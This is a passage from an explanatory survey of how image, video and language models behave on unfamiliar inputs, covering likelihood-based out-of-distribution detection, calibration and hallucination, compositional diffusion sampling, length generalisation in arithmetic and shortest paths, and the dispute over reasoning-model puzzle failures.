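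They also prove that the training objective does not determine the density a model assigns to unfamiliar images. For any bounded density, another density exists that has the same values on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images. Reizinger and colleagues showed the counterpart of this result for impossible prompts. The proof suggests changing what the model can easily learn, for instance by training the flow on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. On such features, flows trained on faces or house numbers detected the other collections almost perfectly, but a flow trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of only 0.73 on house numbers.

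The bias toward simple images extends beyond what this mechanism explains. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found it in flows, autoregressive models, diffusion models and even networks that learn image features without generating anything. Models trained on a single, highly complex image still assigned higher density to simpler images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the effect in rectified flows, a newer relative of diffusion models.

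### Density and the choice of coordinates

Better models might not solve the problem, because density depends on how one describes the input. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. All the squares have the same density when described by side length. If the same squares are described by area a, the density is 1/(2√a), so a square with a 10-centimetre side has ten times the density of one with a 1-metre side.

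In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. One such change makes the density uniform, and then neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything. The result holds even if the model has learned the true distribution exactly. It rules out a general guarantee that these methods detect anomalies, but the coordinates in the proof are contrived, so it does not establish why Glow fails on house numbers.

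A ratio of two densities avoids the difficulty because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. This supports the corrections proposed by Ren and colleagues and by Serrà and colleagues. The user still has to choose the second distribution, which Le Lan and Dinh point out is a guess about what anomalies look like.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, return to the difference between density and probability. For example, a model in three dimensions might generate samples that form a thin disc and, some distance away, an even thinner needle. The disc has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.00001 in the third, while the needle has 1 in one direction and 0.00001 in the other two. Even if only one sample in 10,000 comes from the needle, the density at the needle's centre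 is ten times that at the disc's centre, because the needle has so little volume.

The number of directions in which the data can vary around a point is its local intrinsic dimension, two for the disc and one for the needle. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images resemble the needle. This also accounts for the one-way effect, since complex images fill more volume, and a model that gave them a high density would generate them. Their detector flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its estimated dimension is low. They compared it with earlier methods on the same flow models, with these AUROCs:

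| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on faces | Trained on house numbers, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Compression correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |

Both corrections did worse than plain likelihood in the easy direction, which suggests that researchers fitted them to the well-known failures. The likelihood ratio also fell far short of the 0.931 that Ren and colleagues reported with a different kind of model. The comparison favors the new detector, because its AUROC assumes the best combination of two thresholds, which a user would have to set without seeing the unfamiliar data. Even so, the detector was only moderately good at telling faces from CIFAR-10 images. It gets similar results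 on diffusion models, where it estimates the dimension from the score, but score estimates are less reliable where training images were rare.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model assigns each token a probability rather than a density, so the argument about coordinates does not directly apply. However, Le Lan and Dinh note a similar problem, which is that the probability of a text depends on how it is divided into tokens. Probability also depends on wording, so an answer can have a low probability because the same fact could be phrased in many other ways, or a high probability because it is a common phrase. In cipher experiments by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 often replaced the correct word with a more probable one.

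The usual standard for confidence is calibration. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are right, and likewise for other probabilities. Like accuracy, calibration is an average over a distribution. If the earlier model that is wrong throughout region A reported 98.9% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on the training distribution, but only 69.3% of its answers would be right for the users who often ask about A.

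Calibration does not prevent false statements either. A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1/365, so a date sampled from this distribution will almost always be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model produces such falsehoods, or hallucinations, even under idealised conditions. It adds that later training reduces hallucination but makes the model less well calibrated.

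Users of closed models often cannot see token probabilities and must ask the model to state its confidence in words. The reply is generated text, so its reliability depends on how the developer trained the model to express doubt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. Size alone did not predict how well a model abstained, and some fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters abstained better than untuned models with 70 billion.

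### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations begin as ordinary classification errors, where a model cannot tell a false statement from a true one, and persist because training and grading reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would beat abstaining only when p exceeded c/(1 + c), or 75% for a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the existing, widely quoted benchmarks to change their scoring, because separate tests for hallucination would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

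A penalty works only as well as the model estimates p. A model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions would still answer them, whatever the penalty.

Developers can also reward abstention during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model to answer factual questions when it has the knowledge and to abstain otherwise. These questions made up about 3% of the reinforcement learning data. As training progressed, confident errors on held-out questions became rarer, while accuracy on the questions classed as known stayed roughly stable. Indiscriminate abstention would have lowered that accuracy, so the model had learned to abstain selectively. The questions were self-contained and had a single answer, so the result may not extend to long answers or unfamiliar kinds of problem.

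Measuring abstention takes more than one number. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* proposes reporting both how often a model abstains or hedges and how often it avoids stating a falsehood without qualification. Suppose one model abstains on 70 of 100 difficult questions and gets the other 30 wrong, while another abstains on 20, gets 50 right and gets 30 wrong. If neither hedges its wrong answers, both avoid falsehoods 70% of the time, but the second is far more useful.

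## New combinations of familiar parts in image and video generation

A model can handle an unfamiliar request, even when its probabilities don't show that the request is unfamiliar. Many such requests combine parts that were each common in training, such as a known animal in a new colour. No training set can cover every combination, since ten attributes with ten possible values each give ten billion. Image and video generators therefore have to combine what they have learned, and they do so unevenly. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) give examples from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator of the time, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. It could produce lizards unlike any in its training data, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead.

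### Multiplying distributions and adding scores

One way to specify a combination is to multiply distributions. Suppose a diffusion model has learned the distribution P₀ of rooms in general, P₁ of rooms with a couch and P₂ of rooms with a painting. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, study targets of the form

P(x) = P₀(x)^w₀ · P₁(x)^w₁ · P₂(x)^w₂ / Z

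where the w's are weights and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. With weights of −1, 1 and 1, the target is proportional to P₁(x) · P₂(x) / P₀(x). Biologists have a use for the same formula, because they would like to predict the effect of two drugs together from experiments with each drug alone. The formula is exact if one drug changes only an upstream part of the cell and the other changes only how a downstream part responds to it. Every factor that a drug leaves unchanged then cancels against the same factor in P₀.

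Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes Z. The score of the target is therefore a weighted sum of the scores that the network has already learned:

∇log P(x) = w₀ ∇log P₀(x) + w₁ ∇log P₁(x) + w₂ ∇log P₂(x)

This suggests adding the network's score estimates at each denoising step, which takes little compute. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making images follow their prompts more closely, uses a weighted sum of this kind.

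The method can go wrong in two places. For any distance d between distributions, the triangle inequality gives

d(output, target) ≤ d(output, learned composition) + d(learned composition, target)

The learned composition is the result of replacing the true distributions in the formula with the model's. The first term on the right is sampling error, the failure to draw samples correctly from the learned composition. The second is score estimation error, which comes from the network's imperfect scores.

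Sampling error arises because the sum of scores is exact only for clean images, and denoising starts from noisy ones. Soiffer and colleagues calculate this error for normal distributions. For example, two normal distributions with mean 0 might have variances of 0.1 and 10 and weights of ½ each. Multiplying the weighted densities adds the reciprocals of their variances, each multiplied by its weight, so the true composition has a reciprocal variance of ½ · 10 + ½ · 0.1 = 5.05 and a variance of about 0.2. Denoising with the summed scores instead gives the geometric mean of the variances, √(0.1 · 10) = 1, even if every score is perfect.

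The discrepancy builds up at intermediate noise levels. With noise of variance 1, the two distributions have variances of 1.1 and 11, and the average of their scores is the score of a normal distribution with variance 2, whereas the correct variance is about 1.2. The averaged score therefore pulls samples towards the centre too weakly, and they are still too spread out when the noise is gone. If the two variances are 0.01 and 100 before noise is added, the correct final variance falls to 0.02 while averaging the scores still gives 1, so the ratio between them can grow without limit.

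Feynman-Kac correction, introduced in 2025, corrects for this error by denoising several samples, called particles, at once. It tracks how far the naive steps depart from the correct ones, weights each particle accordingly, and repeatedly replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. Using more particles should make the result more accurate.

### Estimation error in low-density regions

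Soiffer and colleagues tested the correction on points in a plane. Each of two conditions had two clusters of points, and the general distribution had all four. The target lay between clusters of different conditions, about three standard deviations from the nearest centres, where fewer than 1% of a cluster's points fall. In a second version, the conditions shared some clusters, and the target lay on the shared clusters.

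The researchers measured error by the sliced Wasserstein-2 distance, which projects two sets of points onto many lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move for the sets to match. Lower values are better. The table compares the exact scores with a model trained on 10,000 points, with results averaged over 30 training runs.

| Particles | Well-covered target, learned scores | Well-covered target, exact scores | Low-density target, learned scores | Low-density target, exact scores |
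|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.96 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 2.47 | 2.51 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.40 | 1.55 |
| 256 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 2.67 | 1.47 |

On the low-density target, the learned model's results improved as the number of particles rose to 16 and then got worse, while results with exact scores kept improving. The correction still helped overall, since the learned model did better with 256 particles than with one. More training data made little difference. With only 100 training points, the distance at 256 particles was 3.02.

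In a simpler test, the correction made results worse from the start. One condition widened a normal distribution in one direction, the other widened it in the perpendicular direction, and the target was wide in both. Summed scores have no sampling error in this case, so no correction is needed and all particles should keep equal weights. With learned scores, the network's errors alone made the weights differ, and the correction then selected particles based on those errors. The distance rose from 0.39 with one particle to 2.82 with 256, whereas with exact scores it stayed at 0.11.

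Soiffer and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no method applied after training can efficiently sample such targets from a standard diffusion model. Their clearest evidence comes from two-dimensional toy problems. They expect progress to come from changes to training or architecture.

In tests on photorealistic rooms, when rooms with both objects were common in the training data, summed scores usually produced a couch with a wall painting but often failed to produce a couch with a coffee table, since those two have to share floor space. Using sixteen particles fixed most of these failures. When rooms with both objects were rare in the training data, the published samples never showed a couch and a table together, and many were badly warped.

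The missing pairs are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. In Soiffer and colleagues' rare setting, each condition has 95% of its images in one class and about 1.7% in each of the others. The formula then gives a relative weight of 0.95 · 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95 to rooms with only a couch, the same to rooms with only a table, and 0.017 to rooms with both. On these figures, even a perfect sampler would show both objects less than 1% of the time, although Soiffer and colleagues describe the target as almost entirely rooms with both. Only the warping therefore counts as a failure.

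### The order in which models learn combinations

People who use image generators usually write one prompt and leave the network to combine its parts, rather than adding scores for separate concepts. Okawa and colleagues studied how this ability develops, using pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They trained a diffusion model on four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in only one property. The model received each combination as a short code, which ruled out misread prompts as a cause of failure.

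The model first learned the four combinations in its training data. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw shapes that differed in one property from the nearest training example. Around the 40th pass, it quite suddenly began to draw the small blue triangle, which differs in two properties, and by the end it could draw all eight combinations.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication, because a picture is right only if every property is right. In their simplified model, each of n skills has a probability p of being learned at each step, and the probability that the model has learned them all by step t is

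(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If a model has a 50% chance of having learned each of the three skills a combination requires, it has only a 12.5% chance of having learned all three. At 90% each, the chance is 73%. In the experiment, colour was the limiting skill. The model had shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass but still drew most things in red, the most common colour in its training data. The frequency of a property in the training data mattered especially for new combinations, which needed more examples of it than familiar combinations did.

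The model lacked this ability when it was trained on a different set of four examples. The only small shape in that set was a blue triangle, and when asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. It had learned a shortcut that treated size and shape as one property. When the researchers later trained it on missing combinations, it either kept making this error or forgot combinations it had already learned, depending on which combination they added.

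The order of learning partly held for photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties. Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to laboratory mice and warn against applying the results directly to large generators. The experiment shows that a diffusion model can learn to combine properties perfectly from a handful of examples, and that whether it does depends on which examples are chosen.

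### Locality and new images

That diffusion models produce anything new is itself a puzzle. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a training set is finite. The score that minimises the training loss is then known exactly. Up to a scaling factor, it is

Σᵢ Wᵢ(x) · (aᵢ − x)

where x is the current noisy image, aᵢ is the i-th training image (dimmed to match the noise level) and Wᵢ(x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of it. Each training image pulls x towards itself in proportion to that probability. As x moves closer to one image, the probability of that image rises and so does its pull, until x ends up as a copy. A network that learned its objective perfectly could only reproduce its training data.

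Kamb and Ganguli attribute novelty to two limits on convolutional networks. One is locality, which means the estimate at each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The other is equivariance, which means the network applies the same weights everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output. They derived the best estimate of the score that a network can make under these limits. The formula keeps its form, but W now compares patches instead of whole images, and a patch may match one at any position in any training image. Distant parts of the picture can therefore come from different training images. The result is a mosaic of training patches that agree where they overlap, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the image. Equivariance without locality would allow only shifted copies of training images.

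The theory predicts the individual images that small trained networks generate. After Kamb and Ganguli fitted one quantity, the patch size at each noise level, its predictions matched the networks' outputs from the same starting noise with a median r² (the share of variance explained) of 0.94 to 0.96 on four image collections. The theory also explains why some generated figures have the wrong number of limbs, a well-known defect. The patches are small late in denoising, so what forms in one part of a body does not depend on how many limbs have formed elsewhere.

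Locality probably also helps explain the results for rooms, because a couch and a painting occupy separate patches and can form independently, while a couch and a table have to be fitted together.

Most large image generators also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. For a network with attention, the theory's median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention shapes the mosaics into coherent objects, but they have no theory of how. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on their work, still treats this as a potential mechanism.

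### Physical extrapolation in video models

Patches combined in a new way can make a convincing picture, but a convincing video must also follow the laws of motion. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video diffusion models learn these laws. They simulated videos of balls rolling at constant speed, colliding or falling along a parabola, and trained models from scratch on up to 3 million of these videos. Each model received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest.

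For a ball rolling at a constant speed within the training range, the larger model's velocity error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that came from the measurement method alone. When the ball's size or speed was outside the range, the error was 0.427. Larger models and more data reduced the error inside the range but not outside it.

New combinations fell between these extremes. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible sets, and reserved ten for testing. As the training data grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of test videos that human judges found physically implausible fell from 67% to 10%.

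Outside the range, the models' errors resembled their training examples. One model, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes reversed a slow ball's direction after the first frames, which broke the law of inertia but resembled a training video. Another, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues tested scenes in which such properties conflicted and found that the models matched new scenes to training examples by colour first, then size, then velocity and lastly shape.

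These models had at most a few hundred million parameters and were trained only on simple shapes, so their results are weak evidence of how well current systems perform. In tests from 2026, far larger models still had trouble with combinations. *Apple-π* (2026) compares scenes governed by a single law, such as gravity, with scenes where several laws apply in turn. Current video models generally did worse when several laws applied, because the position and speed produced by one event have to become the starting point for the next. They also did worse on real footage than on simulated scenes that followed the same laws.

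In *Dreaming in Distribution* (November 2026), Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues tested four video generators on accidents. They collected 1,487 real clips of falls, spills and cooking mistakes, and marked the moment in each when the accident became unavoidable. The generators received the video up to that moment and had to continue it. In a second test, on 510 of the clips, the researchers added a warning to the prompt. A language model with vision tools wrote the warning from the opening footage alone. The table gives the share of continuations that human reviewers judged to show the same event as the real video.

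| Generator | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% |

Without a warning, the generators mostly continued the routine activity, so a child who had begun to stumble might keep running. A one-sentence text warning was enough for Wan-2.7 to produce many of the accidents, so its failure without the warning seems closer to the pattern McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4, which replaced unlikely words with likelier ones, than to an inability to depict falling. The other three generators improved much less with the warning, and Wan-VACE's videos became less realistic when it attempted the accident.

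The 62.2% figure is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 46% to 78%, and an automated judge put the figure at only 13.2%, although it also ranked Wan-2.7 first. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a stumble does not always end in a fall. Peddi and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for any departure from routine. They do not claim that accidents were missing from the training data, which the developers have not disclosed.

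### Image priors on the wrong subject

A preference for familiar outcomes does more damage when the software is supposed to recover a real image. A CT scanner, for example, measures X-rays from a limited number of angles, and software reconstructs the picture from them. The measurements y are related to the true image x by

y = Ax + noise

where A describes the scanner. If many images fit the measurements, the software needs a prior, a model of what images usually look like, to choose among them. Diffusion models make powerful priors. Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, tested what happens when such a prior has learned from the wrong kind of image.

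In one test, several methods had to fill in a large box blanked out of a photograph. Diffusion priors trained on celebrity portraits gave convincing results on human faces. On a picture of a cat, one of these priors, DiffPIR, filled the gap with part of a human face. Learned regularisers, which are simpler methods that mostly favour smooth regions and clean edges, left a blur. The blur was no closer to a cat, but it was obviously a failed reconstruction.

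To measure the damage, Denker and colleagues reconstructed CT scans of walnuts from 32 angles, using priors trained on four kinds of image. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better and a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error.

| Training images | Diffusion prior (DiffPIR) | Larger regulariser (4 million parameters) | Small regulariser (10,000 parameters) |
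|---|---|---|---|
| Walnut scans | 30.9 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Scans of human organs | 21.4 | 26.6 | 28.3 |
| Drawings of ellipses | 24.7 | 25.2 | 27.4 |
| Faces | 27.6 | 29.4 | 26.5 |

The small regulariser lost at most 2.6 decibels when its training images changed, while the diffusion prior lost up to 9.5. Among the mismatched training sets, the diffusion prior did worst with other CT scans and best with faces, so training on images from a similar source did not protect it. Denker and colleagues suspect that the diffusion models' size, about 80 million parameters, caused the larger drop, but the methods also differ in other ways.

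Checking a reconstruction against the measurements does not reliably expose invented detail. When the scan used few angles, diffusion priors added realistic structures that were absent from the walnut, even when they had been trained on walnuts, and the resulting images still fitted the measurements. In medicine, such a structure could lead to a wrong diagnosis. However, the priors were the only methods that could plausibly fill large gaps in familiar images, and some coped better than the regularisers with errors in the description of the scanner.

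Broader training did not solve the problem in one test by Denker and colleagues, who prompted Stable Diffusion 3.0, a large general image generator, for a CT image of a walnut. It reached 26.8 decibels, slightly below the prior trained only on faces. They tested only one way of guiding the model, and enforcing agreement with the measurements is harder in a model that works on compressed images, so a better method might still benefit from the broader training.

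## Longer and deeper problems in language models

An input can be unfamiliar because it combines familiar parts in a new way, or because it is longer and repeats a familiar operation more times than any training example did. A person who can add three-digit numbers can usually add ten-digit ones, because every column works the same way. In a model, this ability is called length generalisation, and small language models often lack it entirely.

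### Adding longer numbers

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained a small transformer on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. They made each digit one token and padded numbers with zeros on the left, so 349 became 00349. The model wrote its answers starting from the units digit. It added new three-digit numbers with almost 100% accuracy but got every sum with longer numbers wrong.

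The wrong answers followed a rule. For 1349 + 2705, the model gave 1054, which is the sum of 349 and 705. For every pair of numbers below 10,000, its output was

(a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1000. A model trained on multiplication did the same, and gave the product of 128 and 256 when asked for 3128 × 4256. Both models treated an unfamiliar input as the familiar one that remained when they ignored the extra digits.

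This happened because the thousands place always held a zero in training, so the loss did not depend on how the network would handle any other digit there, just as it did not depend on how a model handled the impossible prompts of Reizinger and colleagues. When a variant of the experiment used only training numbers with a zero in the tens place, the model failed on numbers with other tens digits, again in a regular way, although these numbers were no longer than the ones in training. The failures therefore came from a lack of training on nonzero digits in a given position, and longer numbers are only one case of this. Somewhat larger models made the same errors, but all the models tested were tiny compared with commercial systems.

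### Position encoding and the choice of algorithm

Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, ignores their order unless a position encoding supplies it. An absolute encoding gives each position its own learned vector, and the vector for a position that never occurred in training is arbitrary. A relative encoding depends on the distance between tokens instead. Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their positions. For a vector q at position m and a vector k at position n, the comparison is

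(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk)

where Rₘ is the rotation for position m. The result depends only on n − m, so a pattern learned in one part of a text also works in another. Distances greater than any in training still produce unfamiliar values.

The position encoding can make a large difference. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi and colleagues (2023) found that models with a relative encoding trained on five-digit sums could add fifteen-digit numbers. This did not work for multiplication, where the models needed a few dozen longer examples in the training data. *MapFormer* (2025) describes an encoding that depends on the content of the tokens as well as their order. A model using it predicted long texts better than one using rotary encoding at every length tested, but neither was trained long enough for the result to be conclusive.

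Some algorithms are also easier than others for a transformer to express. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of successive operations before it writes each token. In 9999 + 1, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that passes through every column, so a model that writes this digit first has to work out all the carries beforehand. Starting with the units is easier because the model needs only two digits and a carry for each column. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, conjecture that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs if the task can be solved at every length by a short program in RASP, a language whose operations imitate those of a transformer.

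Even if a model can express an algorithm that works on longer inputs, it may learn a different one in training. Xu and colleagues' model took about seven times as long to train when it wrote the answer in the usual order, but its accuracy on longer numbers was zero in either order.

### Error accumulation

Even a model that has learned the right procedure will sometimes make a mistake in carrying it out. If a task has n steps, each step is right with probability p, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability of completing the task is

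pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the success rate is about 37%. It falls to one half at 69 steps with p = 0.99 and at 693 steps with p = 0.999, so a tenfold cut in the error rate allows tasks about ten times as long. An improvement that barely changes results on short problems can therefore greatly improve results on long ones.

The assumptions often fail. Suppose a model gets every step wrong on one problem in 100 and every step right on the others. Its accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of 100-step tasks because its errors are all on the same few problems. Correcting errors also raises the success rate. If a checker catches nine out of ten wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and has the model repeat whatever it rejects, the error rate per step falls to about 0.1% and success over 100 steps rises to about 90%. Reasoning models correct some of their own errors by checking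 their work and backtracking, and external checkers can catch errors using explicit rules. But the formula overestimates success if steps become less reliable as a task gets longer.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an influential study of GPT-4 and earlier models, focused on error accumulation. It tested the models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic-programming problem, in which the answer is built up from the answers to smaller problems. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on small problems made it nearly perfect at those sizes but did not help with larger ones. The researchers also drew each solution as a graph of intermediate results. Correct answers tended to be those where much of the graph had already appeared in training, which suggested that the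 models were matching remembered pieces instead of applying a general procedure. The results are now dated, because the models had not been trained to write long working before answering. In addition, nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-4's training data.

### Shortest paths

A more recent experiment fully controlled the training data and separated several explanations that *Faith and Fate* could not. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps with some streets blocked. The models first learned the maps from 10 million random walks. After this, they could produce legal routes but not shortest ones. The researchers then fine-tuned them on shortest paths of up to 20 steps, all on a single map of 2,000 places. The prompt gave a start and an end, and the model had to write the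 directions without intermediate working.

The models found more than 90% of shortest paths on maps where they had seen only random walks, provided the paths were no longer than those in training. They had evidently learned something general about finding short routes. Their success rate fell sharply on longer paths, on both the training map and new maps.

To find out why, the researchers split each long path into two halves, both within the training length, and gave the model each one as a separate problem.

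| Result | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves correct when posed separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole path correct, among cases with both halves correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

In the longer group, the model failed on about 41% of the paths for which it could solve both halves. It would have solved nearly all of these if long paths were harder only because they contained more places to go wrong. Tong and colleagues call this pattern recursive instability, but the name does not explain it. Unfamiliar positions are an unlikely cause, because the random walks were much longer than the shortest paths. Another possible cause is the distance to the destination, which the model may use to choose a direction. The researchers could read this distance from the model's activations fairly accurately on paths of up to 20 steps, but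 fine-tuning never required the model to represent greater distances.

How well the models did on new maps depended on their training data. With the same small number of examples, success was 94% when every example was a different question, but 82% when there were fewer questions with 32 solutions each. The questions also needed to cover many places. When they covered only 4% of the places on the training map, pairing each place with more destinations raised success from 8% to at most 29%. At 32% coverage, the same change raised it from 47% to 91%. A small test with maths problems and a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. In one category, fine-tuning on a wide range of problem types raised accuracy from 70% to 82%, while giving ten solutions per problem raised it only to 72%.

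None of these changes helped with longer paths, but adding a few longer examples to the training data did. At a length of 30, adding paths of 32 or 34 steps raised success to nearly 90%, though they made up only about 1% of the data. Paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and paths of 80 steps lowered success.

Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct shortest path, did not extend the models' range. Supervised training overfitted if it went on too long. Reinforcement learning stayed stable but never beat the best supervised model. Using extra computation at the time of use, by sampling ten paths and keeping the shortest, raised success at every length, but success still declined as paths grew longer.

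The finding on reinforcement learning may not hold more widely. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning gave vision-language models partial success on real maps with paths longer than those in training. Tong and colleagues point out that correct paths are easy to compute in their setting, whereas reinforcement learning helps most when a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check. Their models were small and could not work through a problem before answering, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about large reasoning models.

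### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made a similar argument about reasoning models. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of counters, ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

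On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well within their token limit. Including the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

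The scoring explains part of the collapse. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. A model that got 99.9% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve 77% of puzzles with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A small, constant error rate could therefore produce a sudden drop in accuracy as discs are added, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning.

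The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Lawsen, with an AI model listed as co-author, made three objections. First, a full solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, more than the models were allowed to write. Second, some of the river puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules. Third, models could solve the 15-disc puzzle when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained errors, but those river puzzles were unsolvable.

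The objections do not explain all the failures. The Hanoi failures began at sizes where a complete answer would have fitted within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on a solvable river puzzle that takes 11 moves, although it could solve a Hanoi puzzle that takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, which would make this another effect of training frequency. Writing a program shows that a model can express the procedure in code, but not that it can carry out thousands of steps by itself, though that difference may not matter to a user who only needs the answer.

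*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the original paper's tests. The models could give the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removed the output limit, but they still had trouble at around eight discs. When given only solvable river puzzles, they easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs. The collapse originally reported on large river puzzles was therefore mostly due to a flaw in the test, while the Hanoi failures reflected, at least in part, a real limitation of the models tested.

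Error correction later overcame the Hanoi limit. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a separate call to a language model for each move, repeated the call and chose the move by vote. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc puzzle without a mistake. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested reliable execution rather than the discovery of a method.

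### Chain-of-thought outside the training distribution

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought, might help with longer problems by turning them into a series of short ones, if the model has learned steps that apply at any length. Chengshuai Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned to apply operations in sequence, such as a shift cipher and moving the letters along the string, and to write out each intermediate result.

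The models solved every problem of the kinds they had trained on but nearly always failed on new sequences of operations. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on shorter and longer ones, often because they added or dropped letters to bring the length back to four. This resembles the sums in which the thousands digits disappeared. The written steps could look sensible and still lead to a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on a small number of new examples quickly repaired many failures, which is consistent with the shortest-path study, where a few longer paths also helped.

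The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reproduces patterns from training and breaks down outside them. One objection is that training a small model on a handful of operations does little to favor a general method, since a narrow one fits the data just as well. Large models are trained on many kinds of problems at many lengths, and a narrow method may not fit them all. The experiment shows that fluent reasoning steps are weak evidence of a general procedure, but it cannot show how often large models lack one.

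### Time horizons in late 2026

Frontier models now complete tasks far longer than those in any of these experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon. It has skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then fits a curve for the model's probability of success as a function of that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this probability is 50%. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them.

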